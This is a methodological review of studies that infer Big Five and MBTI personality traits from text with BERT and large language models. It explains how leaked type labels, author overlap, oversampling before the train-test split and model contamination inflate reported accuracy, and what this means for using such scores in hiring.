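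Naz, Khan and Alharbi (2026) report 97% accuracy for the J/P letter, which they present as conscientiousness. They used BERT-Large, a bigger version of BERT, on an MBTI dataset. Their abstract doesn't include a base rate, other measures of performance, or how they separated training from test data. An uneven split between judging and perceiving types is unlikely to explain most of this result, because the two are more evenly balanced in such corpora (41% and 59% in PANDORA). Saeteros and colleagues got only 76% for the same letter when they fine-tuned the smaller BERT on the Kaggle set.

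Even if the 97% accuracy for the J/P letter is right, it does not apply to conscientiousness. Among PANDORA users with both labels, the J/P letter correlates with conscientiousness scores at 0.575. Reducing a scale to two letters lowers a correlation to about 0.80 of its original value, so the underlying correlation is about 0.575 / 0.80, or 0.72. By the median-split formula, a model that got every letter right would then put 76% of people in the correct half for conscientiousness. A model that got 97% of the letters right would put about 74% in the correct half, which would still be an excellent result.

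The most surprising claim is 93% accuracy in predicting which of all sixteen types a person belongs to, reported by Amirhosseini, Karami and Kalabi in *Advancing Personality Type Prediction*. They compared eight kinds of model on more than 110,000 records from forums, Twitter and blogs. BERT reached the 93%, and a boosted-tree method came second with 86%. Always guessing INTP would be right only a little over a fifth of the time, since INTPs account for just over 24,000 of the records. If mistakes on the four letters were independent, 93% accuracy for whole types would require about 98% for each letter.

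Other work on types gives much lower figures. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* reports that conventional methods typically classify the sixteen types with about 50% to 65% accuracy. It also cites a model that averaged 87% accuracy per letter on the Kaggle set. If mistakes on the four letters are independent, that gives 0.87⁴, or 57%, for the whole type, which is within the reported range. On PANDORA, Gjurković and colleagues predicted the full type correctly for 45% of the users who also had Big Five scores. Their best macro-F1 scores for single letters ranged from 0.61 for N/S to 0.74 for T/F.

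The order of the steps in Amirhosseini and colleagues' procedure may explain some of the difference. To balance the types, they used SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of rare categories by blending real ones. They describe this step before the split into training data (70%) and test data (30%). If they worked in that order, some test examples would be blends of training examples, which a model can classify without learning anything about new people. SMOTE also blends numbers, whereas BERT takes text as input, so it is unclear which test examples the 93% refers to. Employers therefore cannot rely on the 93% as an estimate of how well BERT can type a new applicant.

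### Language models without training

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2024), Peters and Matz asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to estimate Facebook users' Big Five traits from their posts. Matšenas and colleagues report that the estimates correlated with the users' questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.33, and that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. These correlations are a little lower than those of the trained Facebook models, but Peters and Matz needed no labelled users to produce the estimates. Ganesan and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Di Cursi and colleagues, made a more direct comparison. They used the older GPT-3 to classify Facebook users' traits as high or low from their posts, then compared the results with those of Park and colleagues' regression. The regression usually did better, except against some prompts that included questionnaire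 items.

Interview transcripts gave weaker results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* tested GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 518 people. The highest correlation was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 Mini on conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait. Llama's correlations for extraversion and neuroticism were about −0.10, meaning that people it scored higher on these traits tended to measure slightly lower on them. Asking the models to reason step by step before scoring did not raise the correlations.

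The same researchers used another model, GPT-4o Mini, to test different amounts of text. With the first 100 or so tokens of an interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens they were higher for every trait, reaching 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, but the full transcript did no better. The later parts of an interview may have added detail about the event under discussion but little about the person.

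In a 2025 study, Di Cursi and colleagues asked GPT-4 and four small open models (Phi-3, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) for high/low verdicts on personality traits. Of 135 tests across their three corpora, only 13 gave an F1 of at least 0.5 for both verdicts. This is a low standard, since tossing a coin would give about 0.5 for both on the essays, where about half of the writers are high on each trait. Models often fell short because they gave one verdict so often that they missed most people in the other group.

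The most balanced result came from Mistral, which reached about 0.6 for both verdicts on agreeableness in the Facebook updates. But this was the best of 135 results, so it is partly luck, especially with only 250 people. In some of the other tests, high accuracy alone would mean little. On Reddit, for example, the researchers counted only clearly high scores as showing a trait, so a model that never labeled anyone conscientious would classify 82% of the texts correctly.

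Correlations tend to be higher when the model can ask questions. Matšenas and colleagues had 33 people hold twenty short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then fill in the 50-item IPIP questionnaire. In one chat, Gemini began by asking about an important task from the past week and how the person had got on with it. The researchers then used a second prompt to score all the transcripts together. The scores correlated with the questionnaire at 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness.

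With only 33 people, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for conscientiousness runs from 0.09 to 0.67. Matšenas and colleagues call the two methods "statistically equivalent" for three traits because they found no significant difference between the average scores but, as they acknowledge, a small study can easily miss a real difference. More importantly, equal averages don't show that the methods agree about individuals. If Ana's and Ben's scores were swapped, the average would stay the same, but both would be misjudged.

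A larger study also suggests that the questions help. Di Cursi and colleagues report that Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 600 Americans talk to GPT-4 in different settings. Average correlations were about 0.44 to 0.45 when the chatbot set out to assess personality, and lowest when it acted as an ordinary assistant. Such a chat is closer to a spoken questionnaire than to reading someone's posts. An employer could use one openly, but its results are not evidence that software can infer personality from old posts or cover letters.

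Newer models have since overtaken every language model named in these studies, from GPT-3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a model from late 2026 may be more accurate than these results suggest. But the studies show that a fluent, confidently worded personality profile can be nearly unrelated to the person's questionnaire scores, so anyone who wants to use a newer model needs to test it on people whose scores are known.

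### Why a small average error can mean little

Some papers report how far the predicted scores are from the real ones. The mean absolute error is the average distance in either direction. In the earlier example, five people's questionnaire scores (26, 30, 34, 38 and 42) correlated at 0.30 with their text scores (33, 36, 32, 40 and 34). The errors are 7, 6, 2, 2 and 8, for an average of 5.0. Someone who ignored the texts and guessed 34 for everyone would have errors of 8, 4, 0, 4 and 8, for an average of 4.8. The constant guess has the smaller average error, although it can't be used to rank people.

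This happens because most people are near the middle. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, guessing the average for everyone gives a mean absolute error of about 0.80σ. The best straight-line prediction from a text score that correlates at r with the questionnaire gives

mean absolute error = 0.80σ × √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.30, the error is only 5% lower than for the constant guess, and with r = 0.40 it is 8% lower. A useless model would therefore have almost the same average error as one that matches the best Facebook models. The formula also assumes that predictions stay close to the average when the evidence is weak. A language model that often predicts 1s and 5s can have a much larger error than the constant guess, even if it ranks people better.

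*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* shows how misleading a small error can be. The study tested models on 125 Facebook users who had written an average of 867 words each. When GPT-4 answered the questionnaire one item at a time, its mean absolute error for openness was 0.50 on the five-point scale. The users' openness scores had a median of 4.25 and a standard deviation of 0.62, so guessing 4.25 for everyone would also give an error of about 0.50 (0.80 × 0.62). Gemma and Llama had a slightly lower error, 0.47, when they answered the questionnaire without seeing any posts.

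The researchers then divided the users by their real openness scores. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the top quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the bottom quarter. GPT-4 did well on average mostly because it guessed high and these users were unusually open. An employer who used such scores to find people low in a trait would be relying on the model's least accurate estimates.

Posts reduced the error in some cases. When the models answered all the items at once, Llama's error for agreeableness fell from 1.33 without posts to 0.68 with them, and Mistral's for extraversion fell from 1.32 to 0.88. But by the same rough calculation, giving everyone the group's median would have produced smaller errors, of about 0.52 and 0.68. The posts may have done little more than move some very bad default answers towards ordinary ones. GPT-4's results for agreeableness are the most convincing sign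 that a model used the individual's posts, but it did not show the same benefit across all the traits.

The researchers' main benchmark, random draws from a large survey's distribution of scores, is also easy to beat. A model can do so by giving everyone nearly the same score, close to the average. If the guesses and real scores are independent and equally spread out, the average error is √2 times as large as when the guess is always the average. For openness, this means random draws should have an error of about 0.70, close to the 0.68 they had.

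When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's real trait scores instead of posts, it could often produce matching questionnaire answers, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. The difficulty was therefore mostly in inferring the traits from the posts, rather than in filling in the questionnaire.

The researchers chose average error over correlation partly because a narrow range of scores can make correlations look weak. That concern is reasonable, but a narrow range also makes average errors look small. Correlation matters more for a shortlist because the employer needs to know how candidates rank. In the interview study, the two measures gave conflicting results for GPT-4.1 Mini. Its error was smallest (0.54) on openness, where its correlation was at most 0.15. Its correlation was highest on conscientiousness, where its errors were generally above a full point.

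Maharjan and colleagues report mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. On PANDORA posts, their model based on OpenAI embeddings averaged 527, and GPT-4o without training averaged 766. The first error is 31% lower than the second, not 45% lower as they report. Guessing the average score for everyone would give a mean squared error equal to the variance of the scores. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, that would be 100²/12, or 833. GPT-4o would then be only slightly better on average than guessing 50 for everyone, and it would be worse on agreeableness, where its error was 919.

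The trained model's result looks very good by comparison. An error of 527 against a variance of 833 implies a correlation of about 0.61. In a separate high/low test, the embeddings reached AUCs of 0.82 to 0.83, which would correspond to correlations of 0.68 to 0.70. These correlations are about twice as high as Gjurković and colleagues' on the same corpus, even though Maharjan and colleagues used single posts averaging 90 words and Gjurković and colleagues used up to 1,000 comments per person. However, Maharjan and colleagues treated each post as a separate example and divided the posts 80:10:10, so most test posts would come from authors whose other posts were in the training data, and the model could do well by recognising those authors' habits and subjects. Counting dictionary words instead gave AUCs of 0.63 to 0.66, much closer to other studies' results, perhaps because such counts are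 less useful for recognising individuals.

### The results side by side

The table shows the results that can be converted to the same units. Ranges run from the worst-predicted trait to the best, and the conversions assume normal distributions and an even split.

| Study and method | People | Reported as | Correlation | Accuracy on an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues: words and topics, Facebook | About 75,000 | Correlation | 0.31–0.42 | 60–64% |
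| Park and colleagues: words and topics, Facebook | About 4,800 tested | Correlation | 0.38 (average) | 62% |
| Moreno and colleagues: meta-analysis of written language | Many studies | Correlation | 0.26–0.30 | 58–60% |
| Gjurković and colleagues: words, Reddit | 1,608 | Correlation | 0.16–0.33 | 55–61% |
| The same, with predicted types added | 1,608 | Correlation | 0.25–0.39 | 58–63% |
| Saeteros and colleagues: fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa, essays | About 250 tested | Accuracy | 0.28–0.43 | 59–64% |
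| Maharjan and colleagues: embeddings, single Reddit posts | 1,568, probably in both training and test data | AUC | 0.68–0.70 | 74–75% |
| Peters and Matz: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Facebook | Facebook users | Correlation | 0.29–0.33 | 59–61% |
| *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*: GPT-4.1 Mini, interviews | 518 | Correlation | 0.25 (best trait) | 58% |
| Matšenas and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Flash, guided chats | 33 | Correlation | 0.38–0.58 | 62–70% |
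| Soto and John: ratings by peers | 184 | Correlation | 0.42–0.69 | 64–74% |

Models that predict personality from existing text mostly reach 55% to 64% accuracy when tested on new people. These results come from more than a decade of studies, with methods ranging from word counts to GPT-4. Better language models have clearly reduced the need for labelled data, but they have not improved accuracy to a similar degree. This may be partly because a person's posts contain limited information about how they would answer a questionnaire.

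The table omits the MBTI claims because accuracy on one letter can't be converted to a correlation without the base rate, and converting the sixteen-type result requires different assumptions. A vendor who quotes 90% accuracy should be able to give the base rate and the AUC, or preferably the correlation with questionnaire scores, measured on people who were not in the training data.

### Do computers judge personality better than friends?

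*Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (2015), by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, is the usual source of the claim that computers judge people's personalities better than their friends do. The researchers trained models on Facebook Likes, the pages and products that users had endorsed with a click. The models' scores correlated with users' own questionnaire scores at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for ratings by a Facebook friend. The models needed about ten Likes to do better than a colleague and about 300 to do better than a spouse.

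The study did not use text. Park and colleagues' text model, which came from the same Facebook project, averaged 0.38, well below the friends' 0.49. Peer ratings in Soto and John's study agreed with self-ratings at 0.42 for openness and at higher levels for every other trait. No comparable figure in the table supports the claim for written posts.

The comparison between friends' ratings and predictions from Likes also gave the computer an advantage. The researchers trained the models on thousands of people's self-ratings, the same measure they used as the correct answer. The friends had no such training, and they gave their ratings on a ten-item questionnaire, which limits how closely those ratings can match any other measure. If a friend correctly rated someone as less reliable than that person claimed, the researchers counted the difference as the friend's error.

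Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Di Cursi and colleagues, compared GPT-4's personality judgements with people's. They collected four short texts from each of 155 Czech participants: a cover letter, a holiday letter, a complaint and an apology. GPT-4 judged the participants' traits as low, medium or high, but it often answered "high" and rarely "low". The participants' partners, who had known them for years, did better than GPT-4, and so did outside raters, who had no such advantage.

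## Finding leaks and artefacts that inflate accuracy

Most text models correctly classify 55% to 64% of new people as above or below a trait's midpoint. When a study or vendor reports far higher accuracy, a faulty test is usually a more likely explanation than a better model. An evaluator can look for the common faults, starting with the easiest to check. Comparing a result with the base rate takes only arithmetic on published figures. Finding labels stated in the texts requires access to those texts, and most of the later checks require knowing how the researchers divided their data.

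### Comparing accuracy with the base rate

Li and colleagues count 6,676 introverts and 7,478 intuitives among the 8,675 people in the Kaggle set of posts from the PersonalityCafe forum. A program that ignores the text and always answers "introverted" is right for 77.0% of them, and one that always answers "intuitive" is right for 86.2%. Always giving the more common answer is right for 54.1% on feeling/thinking and 60.4% on judging/perceiving.

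Saeteros and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on this set and got an accuracy of 83.4% for I/E and 88.8% for N/S. The I/E result is the larger improvement, at 6.4 points above the base rate compared with 2.6 for N/S. When the researchers hid the names of personality types in the posts and trained the model again, the accuracies fell to 76.4% and 86.2%, no better than always guessing the more common letter in each pair.

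After masking, BERT still did slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.596 for I/E and 0.565 for N/S, where guessing gives 0.5. This didn't show up in the accuracy because intuitive authors outnumber sensing ones by more than six to one. "Sensing" is the better answer only if the evidence in a text is more than six times as common among sensing writers as among intuitive ones, which is rare.

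Researchers can also change the base rate by leaving people out. In one experiment, Kong and Sokolova removed all the sensing types from their Reddit data. Only intuitive types remained, so the model got an F1 of 1.000 for N/S, which raised its average over the four pairs to 0.856. The other three averaged 0.807. Kong and Sokolova pointed out the problem and chose a different model as their best, but a reader who saw only the average would have missed it. An evaluator should ask for the base rate and the AUC or macro-F1 for each pair separately.

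### Searching for stated labels

One of the forum texts that BERT ranked as most typical of introverts came from someone who mentioned being a 24-year-old INFP. A model can get all four letters right for that author from the word "INFP", without learning anything about how introverts write.

To measure how much this matters, Saeteros and colleagues trained BERT on three versions of the Kaggle set: the original, one with type names and their letters replaced by a placeholder, and one with the same share of words replaced at random. Each replacement affected 1.6% of the words, or about four in each 256-word fragment. The random version was a control, because BERT might do worse simply from having less text to learn from.

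| Letter pair | Base rate | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, types masked | AUC, original | AUC, types masked | AUC, random words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I/E | 77.0% | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.739 | 0.596 | 0.729 |
| N/S | 86.2% | 88.8% | 86.2% | 0.735 | 0.565 | 0.751 |
| F/T | 54.1% | 81.8% | 74.8% | 0.816 | 0.744 | 0.814 |
| J/P | 60.4% | 75.7% | 63.1% | 0.743 | 0.600 | 0.731 |

Masking mentions of the types removed about 60% of BERT's advantage over guessing on I/E and J/P, 72% on N/S, but only 23% on F/T. Random masking never changed the AUC by more than 0.016, so the loss of text does not explain these drops.

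Word use suggests why F/T held up better. In the original posts, nearly all the top words for the other three pairs were type names. "ENFP" was the strongest sign of extraversion, with a z-score of 13.8, while the strongest ordinary word for introversion, "music", had only 1.8. For F/T, however, "feel" and "love" had z-scores of about 9 both before and after the type names were masked. After masking, "knowledge", "argument" and "logic" were among the leading words for thinking types.

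### What the word attributions show

Saeteros and colleagues also examined which words BERT relied on, using integrated gradients. This method starts from a blank input, moves in small steps to the real text, and adds up how much each word changes the prediction along the way. A positive score means the word made the predicted letter more likely. The researchers looked only at texts BERT had classified correctly, and only at words that appeared at least ten times in them.

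On the masked posts, the attributions for F/T were easy to interpret. "Feel", "love" and "people" counted towards feeling, and "logic", "argument" and "research" towards thinking. For J/P, "plan" and "work" counted towards judging, and "yeah" and "fun" towards perceiving, but "people" and "time" were important for both. "People" was also a leading word for both introverts and extraverts. The same word can count in opposite directions depending on the sentence, so a list of single words shows only part of what BERT learned.

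The student essays, which contain no comparable talk of types, gave more sensible results. "Homework" and "assignment", for example, counted towards conscientiousness. "Hate" counted towards agreeableness, which makes more sense in context, as one student hated it when their parents had to pay for things. But the researchers judged by reading whether words and passages fitted a trait, and people can find a plausible explanation for many words. Among the whole essays, they found only isolated clear examples for conscientiousness.

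Masking also left plenty of personality jargon in the forum posts. The Enneagram labels "7w6" and "7w8", which mean a type seven with leanings towards six or eight, remained among the strongest signs of extraversion. "Ni", short for introverted intuition, was the strongest sign of judging, with a z-score of 6.2. MBTI enthusiasts regard it as the main mental function of INFJs and INTJs, both judging types, so someone who writes about their "Ni" has nearly stated their type. "Ti", or introverted thinking, was likewise the strongest sign of a thinking type.

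The placeholder that replaced type names itself became the strongest sign of extraversion, with a z-score of 9.3, apparently because extraverts on the forum name types more often. One text that BERT identified as typical of extraverts was mostly a string of placeholders after masking, because it consisted largely of a forum game in which members sort types under letters.

Stray characters such as "â" were the top signs of intuition in the masked posts. They often appear when software misreads curly quotation marks or apostrophes, so they may reflect the device or program that someone used. An evaluator who sees them in a list of influential features should clean the text and retrain the model.

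### How common stated labels are and how to remove them

Li and colleagues looked for three kinds of leakage when they built MBTIBench. Direct leakage is any mention of a type or one of its poles, such as "ENFP" or "introverted". Trait leakage is the use of MBTI terms that narrow down the type, such as "Te" for extraverted thinking. The third kind is information from other personality theories, such as a user's Big Five scores. They found leakage in 31.21% of the Kaggle data, 16.56% of PANDORA and 0.62% of the Twitter data.

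These percentages are probably shares of posts or sentences, since 0.62% of the 96 Twitter users in the sample would be less than one person. The Kaggle figure is consistent with the 1.6% of words that Saeteros and colleagues masked. Kaggle posts average about 30 words, so 1.6% would be roughly one type name for every two posts.

An evaluator can start by searching the text for type names and their plurals, then for function names, Enneagram codes and reported test scores. They can also train a simple classifier on only the counts of these terms. If it does well, a larger model could be using the same shortcut. The posts Kong and Sokolova used would be good candidates for this test because they came from forums named after the types. Kong and Sokolova list removing web addresses, punctuation and emoticons among their cleaning steps, but not removing type names.

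Masking individual terms is the mildest remedy, but it leaves the placeholders and any unlisted jargon in the text. Saeteros and colleagues built their list by trial and error. Li and colleagues instead removed whole sentences by hand, which is more thorough but practical only for a small dataset. For their Reddit corpus MBTI9k, Gjurković and Šnajder excluded all comments from 122 MBTI-related subreddits and replaced the names of types and functions in the rest, according to *Is Personality Prediction Possible Based on Reddit Comments?* (Deimann, Preidt and colleagues, 2024). Excluding such forums loses some data. In Deimann and colleagues' own Reddit collection, about 630,000 of 4.06 million comments came from them.

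The stricter remedy is better for hiring. Few applicants use personality-type terms such as "Ni" in a cover letter, so the test texts shouldn't contain them either.

### Checking for author overlap

Author overlap occurs when a researcher cuts people's writing into fragments and splits the fragments at random between the training and test data. Suppose Ana's posts make six fragments, and five end up in the training data with the label "introverted". The model may learn that people who write about lists and tax returns are introverted. It will then classify the sixth fragment correctly because it resembles the other five, even if these subjects have nothing to do with introversion.

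If the model recognises the authors of a share q of the test texts and has an accuracy of a on the rest, then

measured accuracy = q + (1 − q)a

If a model's true accuracy is 60%, recognising a tenth of the authors raises its measured accuracy to 64%, and recognising half raises it to 80%. Author overlap between the training and test data probably explains Maharjan and colleagues' unusually high AUCs.

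The masking experiment may have the same fault. Saeteros and colleagues cut both corpora into 256-word fragments. They split each dataset into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and held out a tenth of the training data for validation. They don't say in the article whether they kept each author's fragments in the same split.

If the fragments were divided at random, nearly every author in the Kaggle test data was also in the training data. *Extending the Abstraction of Personality Types based on MBTI with Machine Learning* (2021) reports that most authors in the Kaggle set have 6,000 to 10,000 characters of text. That is about 1,100 to 1,800 words, or four to seven fragments. If an author has five fragments and one is in the test data, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training data is 1 − 0.19⁴, or 99.9%.

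In that case, all the AUCs in the masking experiment could be too high. The main conclusion would still hold, because all three versions of the data would share the fault and only masking the types lowered the AUCs much. Overlap might even have made the drop look smaller, since BERT could still recognise some authors by their other habits. It probably didn't recognise many, though, or the masked AUC for N/S would have been much higher than 0.565. The results for the student essays could also be slightly too high, as a typical essay makes about three fragments, but they agree with those of other studies. Saeteros and colleagues have published their data, so others could repeat the experiment with a split by author.

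Kong and Sokolova's cross-validation may have a similar problem. They split the data by post rather than by person, and forum regulars may have written several posts each, so the same person's posts could appear in both the training and test sets.

To test for overlap, the evaluator shuffles the labels among the authors, so that all of Ana's fragments carry Ben's label, and retrains the model. The shuffled labels no longer reflect personality, so a model that still clearly beats guessing on the test data must be recognising authors. Assigning people to the training and test sets before cutting up their texts prevents the overlap. If a public copy of a corpus has no author identifiers, the researcher has to reconstruct them, as Cho and Cheong did for PANDORA.

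### Checking for oversampling before the split

When one category is rare, a model can do well in training by ignoring it. Researchers often respond by oversampling, which adds examples of the rare category. Random oversampling copies existing examples. SMOTE makes a new example from two similar ones:

new example = x + u(x′ − x)

where x and x′ are the feature values of two people in the rare category and u is a random number between 0 and 1. Both methods are legitimate if the researcher applies them only to the training data. If oversampling comes before the split, copies or near-copies of the same person can end up on both sides.

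A medical example shows how much oversampling before the training-test split can inflate accuracy. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, examined studies that predicted premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. Only 38 of the 300 pregnancies in the public database ended early, yet many studies reported near-perfect predictions. Vandewiele and colleagues suspected that eleven of the studies had oversampled before the split, so they rebuilt the methods and compared the results of oversampling before and after it. Individual measurements from the recordings were weak predictors, with the best AUCs roughly between 0.60 and 0.65. The researchers concluded that the near-perfect scores came from testing models on data that had, in effect, been used to train them.

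The same mistake is easy to calculate for the Kaggle set. Suppose a researcher copies randomly chosen authors with the rarer letter until both letters are equally common, then puts 80% of the examples in the training set and 20% in the test set. Now take a program that learns nothing about language. If a test text is identical to a training text, it repeats that text's label, and otherwise it gives the commoner letter. It would get the following results:

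| Letter pair | Average copies of each author with the rarer letter | Rarer-letter test examples with a copy in the training set | Program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| N/S | 6.2 | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| I/E | 3.3 | 93% | 97% |
| J/P | 1.5 | 52% | 76% |
| F/T | 1.2 | 24% | 62% |

The program would classify every new author as intuitive, including those who are sensing types. Its 99.8% accuracy comes entirely from the copies.

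Khan, Ahmad and colleagues (2020), in *Personality Classification from Online Text using Machine Learning Approach*, used random oversampling on the Kaggle set and reported more than 99% accuracy for different letter pairs. They suggested that such a system could help organisations recruit suitable staff. If they oversampled before the split, 99% on N/S would be no better than the result of the program above. Copying single letters couldn't explain 99% on F/T, where the two letters are nearly balanced, so that result would also point to another leak. Amirhosseini and colleagues may have used SMOTE before the split, so their 93% for whole types is suspect for the same reason.

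The size of the test set can reveal the mistake. In the example above, the test set would contain about 1,500 sensing examples, but the whole corpus has only 1,197 sensing authors. An even balance of letters in a test set from a skewed corpus is another sign. Researchers can avoid the mistake by splitting the data first and oversampling only the people in the training set, so that the test set keeps its natural mix. They can also give rare categories more weight in training, which avoids making copies.

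### Feature selection, duplicates and repeated testing

Choosing features before splitting the data into training and test groups can make noise look predictive. Suppose a researcher has 200 people and 10,000 features that have nothing to do with personality. By chance, the best 20 features will each correlate with the trait scores at about 0.24, positively or negatively. If the researcher picks them using everyone's data and adds them together with the right signs, the total will correlate with the scores at about 0.7. Cross-validation afterwards won't reveal the problem, because the people in each test group helped to determine which features were chosen. For new people, the expected correlation is zero. The researcher therefore has to repeat the selection within each training group.

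Duplicates have much the same effect as oversampling, but they can enter a corpus unintentionally. *Extending the Abstraction of Personality Types based on MBTI with Machine Learning* counts 8,675 distinct entries in the Kaggle set, so no two authors have identical text, though parts may still match. Forum members quote one another, and some repeat themselves. One of the texts that BERT found most typical of sensing types contains the phrase "welcome to the forum" at least five times. The phrase is more likely to identify someone who greets new members than to reveal how sensing people think. An evaluator can search for long word sequences that appear in both the training and test data, remove the matches, and see whether accuracy falls.

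Tuning on the test set is harder to detect because it leaves no trace in the data. The evaluator has to ask how many models, settings and prompts the researchers tried, and on whom. Kong and Sokolova varied the number of features in steps of 50 and reported the best results from the same cross-validation they had used to choose the number. With thousands of posts, chance moves the accuracy for a letter by only about half a percentage point, so picking the best of six settings would probably add less than one point, but with 50 test people it could add nearly nine. When the test set is small or the number of attempts is unknown, the safest remedy is to test the model on new people whose data nobody has used for any decision.

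### Checking what a language model has already seen

Even a careful split may not prevent leakage when testing a large language model, because the model's developer may have trained it on the corpus. Anyone can download the Kaggle set from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The site's *Personality Dataset* offers the labelled texts already divided into training, validation and test sets, with 1,735 authors in the test set, and links to copies of the Essays corpus and PANDORA. A model trained on these files could reproduce a person's label from its training data instead of inferring it from the text. The training data could also include the original forum pages, where members' types may appear beside their posts.

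It is unclear how much models' recall of labels has affected published results. Di Cursi and colleagues got weak results from older language models, which suggests that those models weren't recalling many labels. But a newer model may recall more, so a vendor who tests one on a public corpus can't use those results to rule out the problem.

One check is to give the model the first half of a post and have it generate the rest. If the output matches the original word for word, the post was in its training data. If it doesn't, that proves little, because the model may have retained a link between the text and its label without being able to reproduce the text. A better check is to compare the model's accuracy on the public corpus with its accuracy on similar writing that has never been online, such as new essays by people who have just completed a questionnaire. Text written after the model's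 training ended would also work, as long as the writers' older posts don't reveal the same labels.

### What remains after cleaning

Models can still predict declared types better than chance after researchers remove the obvious clues. Yang and colleagues deleted words that matched a personality label and split the data by person. Their model had more evidence than BERT because it used up to 50 posts from each author rather than a single fragment. The table compares its macro-F1 scores with BERT's AUCs after masking. Randomly guessing each letter in proportion to its frequency gives 0.50 on both measures.

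| Letter pair | BERT, masked Kaggle fragments (AUC) | Yang and colleagues, Kaggle (macro-F1) | Yang and colleagues, PANDORA (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I/E | 0.596 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| N/S | 0.565 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| F/T | 0.744 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| J/P | 0.600 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The average macro-F1 was 0.71 on the Kaggle set and 0.59 on PANDORA. Some of that gap may come from jargon such as "Ni" and "7w6", which doesn't match any type label and is probably more common on a personality forum than across Reddit. The two sites also differ in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

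Twitter has almost no stated labels, and the results are modest. Khan and colleagues list Plank and Hovy's accuracies as 72.5% for I/E, 77.5% for N/S, 61.2% for F/T and 55.4% for J/P. By Li and colleagues' counts, always guessing the more common label for those 1,500 users would give accuracies of 64.1%, 77.5%, 58.4% and 58.8%, respectively. The model was about eight points better than this baseline on I/E and three points better on F/T, but no better on N/S and worse on J/P.

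Li and colleagues tested newer language models on MBTIBench's cleaned and relabelled texts. They asked the models for a position on each dimension instead of a letter, and measured the error in tenths of the scale, with extra weight on large errors. On T/F, GPT-4o mini in its simplest version had an error of 2.37, compared with 2.82 for guessing the average position for every writer. On the other three dimensions, its error was slightly larger than that from guessing the average. The model may still have ranked people somewhat better than chance, because this measure doesn't test ranking.

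F/T is the clearest signal in most of these tests, but J/P matters more to an employer because it is the MBTI's nearest equivalent to conscientiousness. BERT's AUC for J/P was only 0.600 once the type names were masked.

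## Testing whether the scores measure personality

A text model can pass every check for data leakage and still measure something other than personality. Suppose a model gives Ana a high conscientiousness score because she writes about her tax return, and most people who wrote about tax returns in the training data were over forty. If conscientiousness rises a little with age, the model will predict new people's scores better than chance, but only because it detects age.

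In *Psychometric and Validity Issues in Machine Learning Approaches to Personality Assessment*, Tay, Woo and colleagues (2020) apply the standards of questionnaire research to scores from social media text. They treat the prediction of people's questionnaire answers as only part of the evidence that a score measures personality. They also ask whether the trait causes the differences in writing, and whether a score means the same thing on other platforms and in other populations.

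### Agreement with people who know the author

Most text models learn from people's descriptions of themselves, so ratings by friends are a useful second standard. Park and colleagues compared their Facebook text scores with the users' own questionnaires and with friends' ratings of the users. The text scores agreed with both and added information beyond the friends' ratings.

The correlation between text scores and peer ratings can show what the text scores reflect. Park and colleagues' scores correlated with self-reports at 0.38 on average, and Soto and John's self-ratings of conscientiousness correlated with peer ratings at 0.53. If a text score reflects people's self-descriptions, errors included, it should correlate with peer ratings at about 0.38 × 0.53, or 0.20. If it reflects only what people and their peers both see, and both kinds of rating capture this equally well, the expected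 correlation is 0.38. A correlation of 0.35 would therefore be good evidence that the text reveals habits other people notice, while 0.10 would suggest that the score mostly reflects what people believe about themselves.

Friends and models can also make the same mistake. Both may rate Ana as agreeable because she is a woman, or base their ratings on the same cheerful holiday posts. A model's agreement with friends' ratings therefore doesn't rule out the confounds discussed below.

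Park and colleagues also checked whether text scores relate to characteristics such as number of friends, political attitudes and impulsiveness in the same way questionnaire scores do. They concluded that text scores can be valid measures of personality. Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, reviewed 220 articles and were more sceptical. Only a fifth of the articles they checked reported separate training, validation and test data. From these, they estimated that text scores can credibly correlate with self-reports at no more than 0.42 to 0.48, depending on the trait. Two questionnaires for the same trait agree much more closely, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.92 in Soto and John's comparisons.

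Novikov and colleagues therefore warn against expecting predicted traits to show the usual relations with life outcomes. The arithmetic supports them. If a text score T correlates with a questionnaire Q, and Q correlates with an outcome Y, the correlation between T and Y can lie anywhere in the range

r(TQ) × r(QY) ± √[(1 − r(TQ)²)(1 − r(QY)²)]

If text scores correlate at 0.45 with questionnaire scores, and questionnaire scores correlate at 0.25 with job performance, the correlation between text scores and job performance could be anywhere from −0.75 to 0.98. The extremes are very unlikely, but a vendor still can't use research on questionnaires to show that its text scores predict job performance, so it has to test the text scores directly.

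### Whether the traits stay separate

A conscientiousness score should be related to conscientiousness much more closely than to agreeableness. Suppose the two questionnaire scores correlate at 0.20, the two text scores correlate at 0.65, and the correlations between text and questionnaire are:

| | Questionnaire conscientiousness | Questionnaire agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Text conscientiousness | 0.30 | 0.26 |
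| Text agreeableness | 0.24 | 0.32 |

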